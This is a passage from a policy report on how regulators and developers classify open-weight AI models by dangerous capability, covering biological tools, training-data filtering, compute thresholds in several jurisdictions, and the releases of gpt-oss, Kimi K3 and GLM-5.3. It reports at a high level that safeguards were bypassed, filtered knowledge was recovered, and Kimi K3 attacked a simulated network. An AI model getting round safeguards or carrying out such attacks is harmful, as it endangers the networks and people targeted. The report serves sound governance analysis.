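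This index counts availability against a tool, so an open tool could be Red while a closed one with the same capabilities was Amber. This is reasonable for deciding which tools need attention soonest, but the large share of open tools in the Red class is therefore not good evidence that open tools are more capable. Under a marginal-risk test, the availability of a hazardous tool would instead be a reason to be more lenient with similar ones.

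Outsiders cannot easily check the classifications. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not name the tools it assessed. Naming them would help scientists and regulators, but it would also show people seeking to misuse the tools which ones are most promising. RAND is building a successor that will publish summaries and share detailed assessments only with trusted governments. It also plans a calculator that lets developers estimate the risk of their own tools, but says the result will not certify that a tool is safe.

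The index also goes out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared within the previous 18 months, and they came from 24 countries. Many biological tools need only modest computing power and public data, so a regulator can't keep track of them by watching a few large companies. Guerra is more worried about open tools and data from universities and research institutes than about pharmaceutical companies, which already restrict access to many of their tools.

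NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes managed access for biological tools. Developers would assign each tool a risk level, offer different tiers of access and check that users are legitimate. The scheme resembles the tiers in *Beyond the Binary* and is just as vulnerable to leaks. But it may suit biology better, because many of the tools have a fairly small community of specialist users.

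### Leaving hazardous data out of training

A developer can try to make an open model safer by leaving hazardous material out of its training data. Evo 2's developers excluded genetic data from viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. As intended, the released model was poor at making predictions about those viruses, but it could still be useful for the rest of biology.

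*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that such exclusions may not be enough on their own, because others can sometimes recover part of the missing capability. A low score on the released version of a biological model may therefore be a poor guide to what a determined user could get from it.

Filtering has lasted better in language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the full set of documents and others on sets without documents about dual-use biology. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the main training set. The researchers tested the models on harmless multiple-choice questions that indicate whether a model has related hazardous knowledge.

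The filtered models did much worse on these questions, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. Even after 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, the filtered models remained substantially resistant to learning the missing material. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

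One known limit of filtering is that a filtered model may not remember a dangerous fact but can still read and explain a document that contains it, if somebody supplies one, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that another kind of safeguard helped with this, but none of the defences they tried withstood every combined attack.

Nobody knows how much more training it would take to restore the knowledge. The 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the 550 billion the researchers trained each model on, so a well-funded misuser could train on far more. The models were also much smaller than the leading open ones, and even the unfiltered model answered only about half of the test questions correctly. A frontier model might work out some of the missing material from general biology, but experiments on small models cannot show whether it would.

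### A class for filtered models

If filtering works, a regulator could put filtered models in a separate class with easier conditions for release. This would reward developers for a precaution that lasts longer than refusals. If Greenblatt is right about how much filtering would reduce the risk, the benefit would be large and the drawbacks small.

But "filtered" describes how a developer made a model, and two filtered models can differ greatly. Suppose the maker of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, trains one version on ordinary data and another on filtered data. A regulator tests both on 100 questions about hazardous biology and treats a score of 60 as dangerous.

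| Condition | Ordinary data | Filtered data |
|---|---:|---:|
| As released | 70 | 25 |
| After a small amount of further training | 72 | 30 |
| After a large amount of further training | 76 | 62 |
| With relevant documents supplied | 80 | 65 |

The filtered version is clearly safer for most users and would slow down someone with a small budget, but it still exceeds the threshold in two of the four conditions. If the class exempted filtered models from further testing, the regulator would not discover this. A developer could also filter carelessly and claim the same exemption.

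It would be better to treat filtering as a safeguard and base the rating on the model's worst-case scores. If those scores stayed low after serious attempts to raise them, the model would get a lower rating, so the developer would benefit from filtering without needing a special class. The regulator would also have to test the model with search tools and documents, because many people will use it that way.

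Outsiders can't easily check how training data was filtered without access to it, and most developers of open-weight models keep it private. O'Brien and colleagues released their models, data and code, so others can examine what they removed. Most companies probably won't do the same with a frontier model, but they could give a government institute private access to the data.

A class for filtered models would be even harder to extend to cybersecurity. Hazardous virology is a fairly narrow subject that a developer can try to leave out. But finding and exploiting software flaws draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, and a model without that skill would be much less useful.

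### How biology differs from cybersecurity

Biology has fewer public results than cybersecurity. When UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 before its weights came out, they reported only on its cyber capabilities. CAISI's biology tests of GLM-5.2 measured the model's willingness to answer, not its skill. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of what a model can do in biology might help someone misuse it. But secrecy also means outsiders can't estimate the capability gap in biology the way they can in cybersecurity.

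Biological defences also take longer and cost more than software defences. A software company can write a patch in days and send it to millions of computers, although hospitals and utilities may be slow to install it. A new vaccine usually takes years, as Amodei points out, and health services then have to give it to people one at a time. If a contagious virus escapes, no equivalent of a software patch can stop it from spreading, and society might be left with both a virus and model weights that it cannot recall.

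A language model cannot cause a pandemic by itself. A Belfer Center report on AI and biotechnology attributes the risk to a combination of AI models, biological data and manufacturing. Someone has to obtain materials and carry out the work, which gives governments other ways to intervene, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. By contrast, an AI agent can complete a cyberattack without any physical work, as Kimi K3 did on a simulated network.

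The trial suggests that test scores exaggerate how much models help novices, which is a reason to set the threshold for biological risk high. But the possible harm is so large and so hard to reverse that a regulator might still prefer to set it low. In cybersecurity, a regulator can measure complete attacks and adjust the threshold as defences improve, so a moderate mistake is easier to correct.

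One classification can cover both cybersecurity and biology only if it rates a model separately for each. GLM-5.3 could belong in the top class for cybersecurity and a lower one for biology, and a single label would not show the difference. The classes could have the same names and consequences in both fields, as they do in OpenAI's framework, as long as each field had its own tests. Specialised biological models would need another set of tests and would have to be classified whatever their size.

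### Evidence that is still missing

Researchers could repeat the laboratory trial with three groups. One would use the internet alone, another a leading open model, and the third a closed model with its normal safeguards. The difference between the open-model and internet groups would measure the open model's uplift, and the difference between the two AI groups would show how much the closed model's safeguards matter. If 6.6% of people succeed with the internet alone, the trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as in 2025, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. Tracking intermediate steps could reduce that number.

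The researchers should also give the same models the usual knowledge tests. If the open-model group did no better than the internet group despite the models' expert-level scores, regulators could stop treating such scores as a sign that a model makes novices dangerous. If the open-model group did much better, the scores would be a more useful warning than the 2025 trial suggests, and the case for holding back more capable open models would be stronger. A separate trial with trained biologists would be needed to test whether models help skilled people more.

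An independent laboratory could test biological AI tools by asking specialists to solve harmless research problems with and without each tool, and with and without an AI agent to operate it. The results would show whether a tool's size or training compute could work as a first screen, and whether the index's Red tools help specialists more than its Amber ones.

Filtering needs a test at the scale of a leading open model. A developer could train filtered and unfiltered versions, and a secure laboratory could measure both after further training at several budgets and with documents supplied, publishing only the scores. If a group with $1 million could not bring the filtered version near the danger level under any of these conditions, a regulator would have good reason to give it a lower rating. If supplying documents was enough to bring it near that level, filtering would deserve much less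 credit, even if further training had little effect.

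## How laws and government programmes sort open models

Lawmakers had to classify models before anyone had agreed on how to measure dangerous capabilities. Most laws now in force sort models by training compute, which a developer can estimate before training and without running a dangerous test. The US government has since turned to a classified test of cyber capabilities, and China has drafted a list of AI technologies that would need export licences.

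### Two abandoned American rules

Executive Order 14110 defined dual-use foundation models by what they could do, but there was no official test for this in 2023, so the order set temporary compute thresholds for reporting. A company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the data was mainly biological sequences such as genomes, had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, how it protected the weights, and the results of its safety tests. This applied equally to open and closed models, and the order did not stop anyone from publishing weights.

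The biological limit was a thousand times lower than the general one, which made a real difference. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter and each unit of training data. The larger version of Evo 2, the open genome model, has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion units, so its training took about

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

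That is 22 times the biological limit but about 2% of the general one. The 7-billion-parameter version was trained on 2.4 trillion units, which works out to almost exactly 10²³ operations. President Trump revoked the order a month before Evo 2 appeared, so the rule never applied to it.

In January 2025, the Biden administration added model weights to its export controls. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the rule did not cover published weights, so it excluded many open models, depending on their licences.

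The export rule also used open models as a baseline. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, it exempted any closed model trained with less compute than would be needed to match the best open model. Each stronger open release could therefore have removed some closed models from control. This made sense for an export rule, since there is little point in restricting a model weaker than one anyone can download. But a developer could also avoid needing a licence by publishing its model's weights. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

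### The European Union's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which are essentially foundation models, and places stricter duties on those with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities, number of users or other criteria. The Act therefore uses compute to classify models provisionally, and the Commission can change the classification after assessing the individual model.

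The presumption is based on a comparison with the frontier, because the class is meant for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice said they had therefore assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered. This comparison works poorly for open models, because a model that trails the frontier can still be dangerous.

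The Act exempts developers of open models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and from supplying information to companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. To qualify, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a developer must release the model under a licence that allows people to use, change and share it, and must publish the weights along with information on the architecture and use. Commission guidelines from July 2025 exclude models whose licences forbid commercial use or limit the number of users. Meta's Llama models would probably not qualify, because their licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

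A model with systemic risk loses the exemption, however open it is. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 104* explains that an open licence is not enough to excuse the developer of such a model from the Act's duties. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, as the developer of a closed model must. These duties do not prohibit publishing the weights.

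### Relying on another model's assessment

Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Those that don't follow it must show the Commission that they have other adequate means of complying (Eduverse, *General-purpose AI models*). Under the Code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), each model is judged individually, but a developer can do less work for "similarly safe or safer models".

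The developer first needs a reference model that has passed the full assessment. It must also know that model well, including its design, capabilities and safeguards. A developer knows these things about its own models, and may be able to learn them about a rival's open model. The new model qualifies if it scores no higher than the reference on relevant quick tests, the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, and no known difference between the two would raise the risk. The developer can then skip the independent outside evaluation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it also need not publish a summary of its safety report.

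This is stricter than the shortcuts OpenAI and Meta use for models derived from their own earlier ones. For example, GLM-5.3 could not have relied on an assessment of GLM-5.2, because GLM-5.3 scored clearly higher. The weak point is the choice of quick tests, because tests of general ability alone could miss a large gain in cyber skill. A closed model is also a poor reference for its own open version, because outsiders can do much more with a model when they have its weights.

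Another part of the Code uses the best open model as a baseline, much as the American export rule did. A developer does not have to follow the Code's measures against theft if its model is less capable than one whose weights people can already download. But a model can be weaker in one field and stronger in another, so the developer would have to decide which capabilities count.

### Models that others have changed

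The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The American export rule had a similar test for closed models built on open ones, based on 25% of the original and modification compute combined, with a minimum of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The two proportions are equivalent, because if the original took C operations and the modification M, then M = 0.25 × (C + M) gives M = C/3.

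The one-third limit allows a lot of further training. Epoch AI estimates that training gpt-oss took 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, so someone could use about 1.6 × 10²⁴ more to modify it without becoming a new provider. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Then $1 million, the smallest budget that Wallace and colleagues imagined for a misuser, would buy 500,000 chip-hours, or about 7 × 10²³ operations, which is less than half the limit. The gap matters more for honest companies than for criminals, who would ignore the rule anyway. An honest company could make an open model more dangerous and publish the result without having to assess it as a new model.

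### European enforcement in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after the start date, so the extra time did not apply to that model.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Z.ai's turnover was $105 million in 2025, so 3% would be about $3 million and the €15 million maximum would apply. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall would not reach downloaded copies.

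Foreign developers are harder for EU regulators to reach. According to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, companies outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there, but developers of open models are exempt unless their model has systemic risk. The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer, although Chinese companies make most of the capable open models.

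### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about serious incidents. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

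SB 53 does not exempt open models. Its definition of deployment includes giving other people a model to modify or copy, which covers publishing the weights. However, its security provisions apply only to weights that the developer has not released.

The law also uses a form of marginal-risk test. A model's output does not count towards catastrophic risk if people can find substantially the same information in a source "other than a foundation model". The baseline therefore excludes earlier foundation models, so a developer can't defend its model by showing that a rival's already provides the same information.

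New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended to be close to SB 53 and uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed this ban. Both laws require disclosure and let developers decide whether to publish the weights.

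The $500 million revenue limit spares start-ups and universities, but a company's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was about a fifth of the limit, yet its GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open model CAISI had tested.

### Which models the compute limits catch

The table applies the limits to five models. The figures for gpt-oss, GPT-5 and Grok 4 are Epoch AI's estimates, the one for Llama 3.1 is Meta's own, and the one for Evo 2 comes from the calculation above.

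| Model | Weights | Training operations | 2023 order | EU presumption | California and New York |
|---|---|---:|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Open | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below | Below |
| Evo 2, larger version | Open | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Above (biological limit) | Below | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Below | Above | Below |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Below | Above | Below |
| Grok 4 | Closed | About 5 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above | Above |

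Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, is the only open model here above the EU's compute limit. Newer open models may well have used more compute, but all eight from May 2025 to January 2026 in Epoch AI's estimates fall below the limit, so the Commission would have had to designate them individually to put them in the same class.

Lowering the limit to 4 × 10²⁴ would have caught them, along with many models that pose little danger. That might be acceptable in Europe, where the consequence is an assessment rather than a ban. But smaller companies would find the assessments harder to afford, and the EU would have to deal with many more than the 15 companies its Code was written for.

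### The American cyber test

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sorts models by a classified benchmark of cyber skill and drops compute as a criterion. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what counts as a "covered frontier model" after consulting other officials. Developers may ask for a ruling on a model they are still building, and may help the government choose trusted partners to receive it early.

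This is a test of individual models, and the order does not mention open weights. The order also forbids officials to use it as authority for requiring a licence to develop, publish or release a model. Companies may still feel some pressure to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that those that decline could be at a disadvantage when the government awards contracts or when trusted partners are chosen. President Trump had withdrawn an earlier version of the order over concerns that it could make American companies less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

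The procedure suits closed models better than open ones. It gives the government 30 days of access before a model is released to trusted partners, and the developer of a closed model can then widen access gradually. The developer of an open model can do this only by keeping the weights private for a while, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3.

A secret benchmark has an advantage over public ones because developers can't train their models to pass it. But outsiders can't check whether the threshold is sensible or whether the NSA applies it consistently. The order also covers only cyber skill, so a model's ability to help with biological weapons would not make it qualify.

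### The exemption for American open models

The exemption for open models comes from the framework that officials wrote to carry out the order. They presented it to AI companies on 4 August 2026 but did not publish it, so public knowledge of it comes from unnamed sources. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that three of these sources told POLITICO the vetting would not apply to open models. The Wall Street Journal's sources gave a similar account. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber skill, and that the definition of "state-of-the-art" is vague enough for companies and the White House to read it differently.

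Exempt open models could face review later if their capabilities jump, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) reports that the White House had no plans to release the framework, and CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House still had not released it.

If these accounts are right, the government applies a category rule before its test of individual models. Suppose Heron Code, the invented model from earlier sections, has a cyber score above the secret threshold. Its maker would be expected to submit it for testing if the company offered it as a closed service, but not if the company published the weights, even though the company could no longer correct a mistake after publishing them.

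The best defence of the exemption was that open models were not as capable as the top American ones, as Dahlkamp and colleagues noted. That defence weakened ten days after the meeting, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks. The framework would not have covered GLM-5.3 in any case, because it applies only to American models.

Despite the exemption, the government can still test open models by other means, as CAISI has done with Kimi K3 and other Chinese models. Britain has no legal class for dangerous open models either, and its AI Security Institute relies on developers' cooperation. A bad test result has no automatic legal consequence in either country.

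### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules, but none had become law by early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

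For open models, the most important difference is when the government could act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. If this applied equally to published weights, the government would decide before release, the only point at which a refusal could still work. But a rule this strict needs a more accurate test than a rule that only requires a report.

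The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine a model before its developer decided whether to publish it. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. This liability could be a heavy burden for open developers, and lawmakers would need to decide who is responsible when someone else has retrained the model. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, about three times as long as most estimates of the capability gap in cybersecurity.

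Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Its effect on open models would therefore depend largely on how the new regulator chose to evaluate them and when it used its power to block a release.

### China's draft export controls

China's rules have focused on public services rather than model weights. Its 2023 regulation on generative AI applies to companies that offer generative AI services to people in China, so it largely doesn't cover developers that only publish weights. The voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee first issued in 2024, warns that flaws in a foundation model can spread to the models built on it. A 2025 revision grades risk by how capable a system is, where people use it and how widely. Neither the regulation nor the framework sets a level of dangerous capability above which a developer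 must keep its weights private.

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thought that, as of August 2026, the Chinese government had not yet decided how to balance development and security. Some observers took President Xi Jinping's call for more open-source AI in July as a commitment to open models. Webster disagrees, noting that Xi also called for security and control in that speech and that the 2023 regulation gives equal emphasis to development and security.

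On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the list includes technologies for models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would apply to running a restricted model overseas, but not to using one through a website, an app or a programming interface.

Under export rules proposed by China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. The weights of GLM-5.3 could therefore still circulate freely, but a successor might need a licence if it used a listed technology. The ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable and says one of its aims is to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies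 must register exports of the listed technologies in advance (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026).

A licence requirement would let officials examine a model before its weights spread, an opportunity the American framework apparently does not provide for open models. But the requirement applies only to listed technologies, and a dangerous model could use only unlisted methods. Officials may also refuse a licence for other reasons, such as keeping an advantage over American companies, so a refusal would not be good evidence that a model is hazardous.

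### The regimes compared

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | What puts a model in the class | Treatment of open models | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological data | Same reporting as closed models | Missing capable models trained efficiently |
| EU AI Act | In force | Presumption at 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Less paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk | Missing open models that trail the frontier but are still dangerous |
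| SB 53 and RAISE Act | In force; from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for developers earning over $500 million | No exemption | Missing dangerous models from smaller companies |
| Executive Order 14409 and its framework | Voluntary, framework unpublished | Classified cyber test | American open models exempt, according to press reports | Leaving out a dangerous model because it is open |
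| Chinese export controls | Draft | Use of a listed technology | Simplified licensing, or exempt if already public | Missing models that use unlisted methods, delaying harmless ones that use listed ones |

The most likely mistake in nearly every row is missing a dangerous open model. This is partly because governments wrote most of these rules with a few large American companies in mind that mainly sell closed models. The EU comes closest to addressing this, because the Commission can designate a model that falls below its compute limit. That power will help only if officials learn about a model's capabilities before its release.

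### Where controls can still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. Events in June had shown that closed models are much easier to control. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Nearly three weeks later, the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards.

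*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary on the episode, says the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. But it did work in a narrow sense, since access stopped and later resumed. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same letter would not have affected existing copies.

A government can best control an open model before release, through its developer. It can require tests or a licence then, but only from companies within its reach, so the United States cannot count on controlling Z.ai this way, nor China on controlling Meta. American law may also limit what the government can demand of its own companies. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme.

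Governments can also control access to models through hosting sites and cloud companies. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that export controls fail to achieve their aims and that companies providing access to models are often better placed to act. How well this works depends on a model's size. At one byte per parameter, Beam's 501 billion parameters take up 501 gigabytes, so running it requires at least four of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. Many people would have to rent these chips, and a cloud company could check who they are and what they run. The smaller version of Evo 2 would take up 7 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary laptop, where no company could monitor its use.

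Some American officials have considered going further against Chinese models. MacCarthy writes in Tech Policy Press that officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions in retaliation for Chinese companies' alleged copying of American closed models. By September, Lawfare reported, there was talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table". A year earlier, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had suggested that the government opposed export controls on open models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

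Liability could keep Chinese models off the main American platforms, but it would sort models by country of origin instead of danger, so it would cover weak Chinese models but not stronger American ones.

Just Security argues that export controls would also do little about domestic misuse and would require developers to check who their users are, which is incompatible with letting anyone download a model. It recommends judging open models one at a time instead. Governments could do that before release, but only for developers who cooperate or are within their reach.

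## What developers did with evaluation results

Current laws mostly let developers decide whether to publish a model's weights, so a test result has little effect unless the developer acts on it. Between August 2025 and the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Meta each released open models or planned to. Only Z.ai visibly changed its plans because of test results, and it held the weights back for about two weeks.

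### OpenAI and gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets anyone modify them. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains the decision. OpenAI first confirmed that the larger model, in the form it planned to release, was below the High threshold in all three fields of the company's framework. Because outsiders could retrain the model, OpenAI also considered two other questions.

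OpenAI considered two questions about releasing gpt-oss. The first, about absolute risk, was whether attackers could fine-tune the model until it reached High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the worst-case tests and concluded that the model would stay below High. The second, about marginal risk, was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI decided that it would not, because on most tests at least one existing open model, with no extra training, came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

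Suppose a developer won't release a model that solves 60 or more of 100 hazardous tasks after fine-tuning, or one that is far ahead of the best open model. A model could meet one of these conditions for release and fail the other.

| New model, after fine-tuning | Best open model so far | Absolute risk | Marginal risk |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 50 | 70 | Release | Release |
| 65 | 70 | Hold back | Release |
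| 50 | 35 | Release | Hold back |
| 65 | 35 | Hold back | Hold back |

For gpt-oss, both answers favoured release, as in the first row, so we cannot tell from this case which one OpenAI would have followed if they had conflicted.

OpenAI assessed the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss only in biology. It might have reached a different conclusion in cybersecurity, where gpt-oss clearly raised the best score by an open model on Cybench in CAISI's comparison. OpenAI would probably have released the model anyway, because its cyber capability was well below OpenAI's High threshold. Still, a developer that checks marginal risk in only one field can miss a large increase in another.

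The decision is easier to check than most because OpenAI had published its High threshold before the tests, and its model card lists which of the outside experts' recommendations it adopted and which it did not. OpenAI also filtered hazardous material out of the training data, especially material on biosecurity, reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o.

### Moonshot AI and Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 early in 2026 without publishing a safety evaluation, so outsiders could not tell whether testing had influenced the decision. They learned more about Kimi K3 because the British and American institutes published their joint assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights.

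The UK AISI and CAISI assessment of Kimi K3 had no visible effect on the model's release. The institutes reported what the model could do but made no recommendation about its weights, and neither could have ordered a Chinese company to delay the release. By 13 August, MacCarthy was discussing Kimi K3 as one of the open models already in circulation.

The results could also have supported either releasing Kimi K3 or withholding it. A reviewer could reasonably have approved the release because the model was well behind the best closed models. But compared with other open models, there was more reason to object, since it was better than GLM-5.2, until then the most cyber-capable of them. It had also completed an attack on a simulated company network, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations during the tests.

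Even a developer that wanted to respond would have struggled to do much in four days. The assessment was more useful to defenders, who learned that an open model capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks was due for release.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June, 22 days before CAISI (2026) finished assessing it. The company announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but withheld the weights, and wrote in the model card that cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai planned to publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening its safeguards.

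Z.ai used a staged release, in which a developer gives a model to progressively larger groups and can stop if it finds a problem. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reported on 18 August that only trusted partners had access at first. While the weights were still private, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* listed subscriptions and an API through which customers could use the model. Z.ai could have reversed either of these steps, but not the publication of the weights.

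The company described three safeguards: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. It also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws.

Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security companies helped Z.ai test its model, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Together they found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. This is good evidence that the model can help defenders, but it does not show how well the model resists misuse.

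Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights. He took the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open models. The staged release resembles the yellow zone that Tse and colleagues propose between full release and suspension.

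### What the delay achieved

Critics quoted by Baptista and Chen said that safeguards become harder to enforce once people can download and alter a model. Only one of the three layers Z.ai described, the trained refusals, is part of the weights. Z.ai also said it would reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. It can enforce this restriction on its own service, but on other people's computers only if the published model lacks those skills.

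Later tests suggest that the published model kept its cyber capabilities. In the autumn, CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute recorded ExploitBench scores similar to the one Z.ai had announced in August. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards in most of their simulated tests. These results make it unlikely that the two-week delay to harden the model produced strong protection. The hardening may still have helped a little, but nobody has published the same tests on the earlier version for comparison. Cornelißen (2026), writing for the German website KIberblick, concluded that outsiders could not judge what the delay had achieved.

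Z.ai could have made this easier to judge by publishing results from the security assessments that were the reason for the delay, but its model card gives none. The card does list scores on 16 benchmarks, three of them for cyber skill, with detailed notes on how Z.ai ran the tests. For example, according to the notes, the two-hour and six-hour limits on one cyber test are adjusted for how fast each model produces text, so they don't correspond to actual elapsed time.

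Before it finished those assessments, Z.ai had also announced roughly when it would publish the weights. A bad enough result might have changed the date, but the company seems to have been deciding when to publish them rather than whether to.

The two weeks between GLM-5.3's announcement and the release of its weights were too short for a thorough outside review. CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2. If it had received GLM-5.3 on the day of the announcement and taken as long, it would have finished on 5 September, about a week after the weights came out. A narrower review could have been finished in that time, since the joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared seven days after that model's launch. The American and Japanese institutes published their results on GLM-5.3 weeks after people had started downloading it.

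The delay still gave partners a head start in finding and fixing flaws, though a much shorter one than the four months Anthropic's partners had with Mythos Preview. It also set a precedent that other developers could follow with a longer delay.

Cornelißen doubts that the release lowered the barrier for attackers as much as the headlines suggested. Even the most heavily compressed version of GLM-5.3 takes up 217 gigabytes, and someone who could afford the hardware to run it could also have paid $20 for access to a commercial model. But Cornelißen acknowledges that no provider can cut off a person who runs their own copy. For an attacker whom commercial services would refuse or ban, that may matter far more than the cost.

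### The licence and the smaller model

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence but wrote a new licence for GLM-5.3. Both noze and Cornelißen read the new licence and found it close to MIT, with one added condition. A company that sells access to models, and whose group earns more than $10 billion in a year, must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use, and Z.ai decides what the review covers.

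This condition is poorly targeted as a safeguard against misuse because it applies to the largest cloud companies, which are better placed than most to check their customers and detect abuse, but not to small hosting companies or private users. It may strengthen Z.ai's bargaining position more than it improves safety.

The two accounts differ by three days on when Z.ai published the weights, which matters little to the case. Cornelißen gives 28 August, exactly two weeks after the announcement, and noze gives 25 August.

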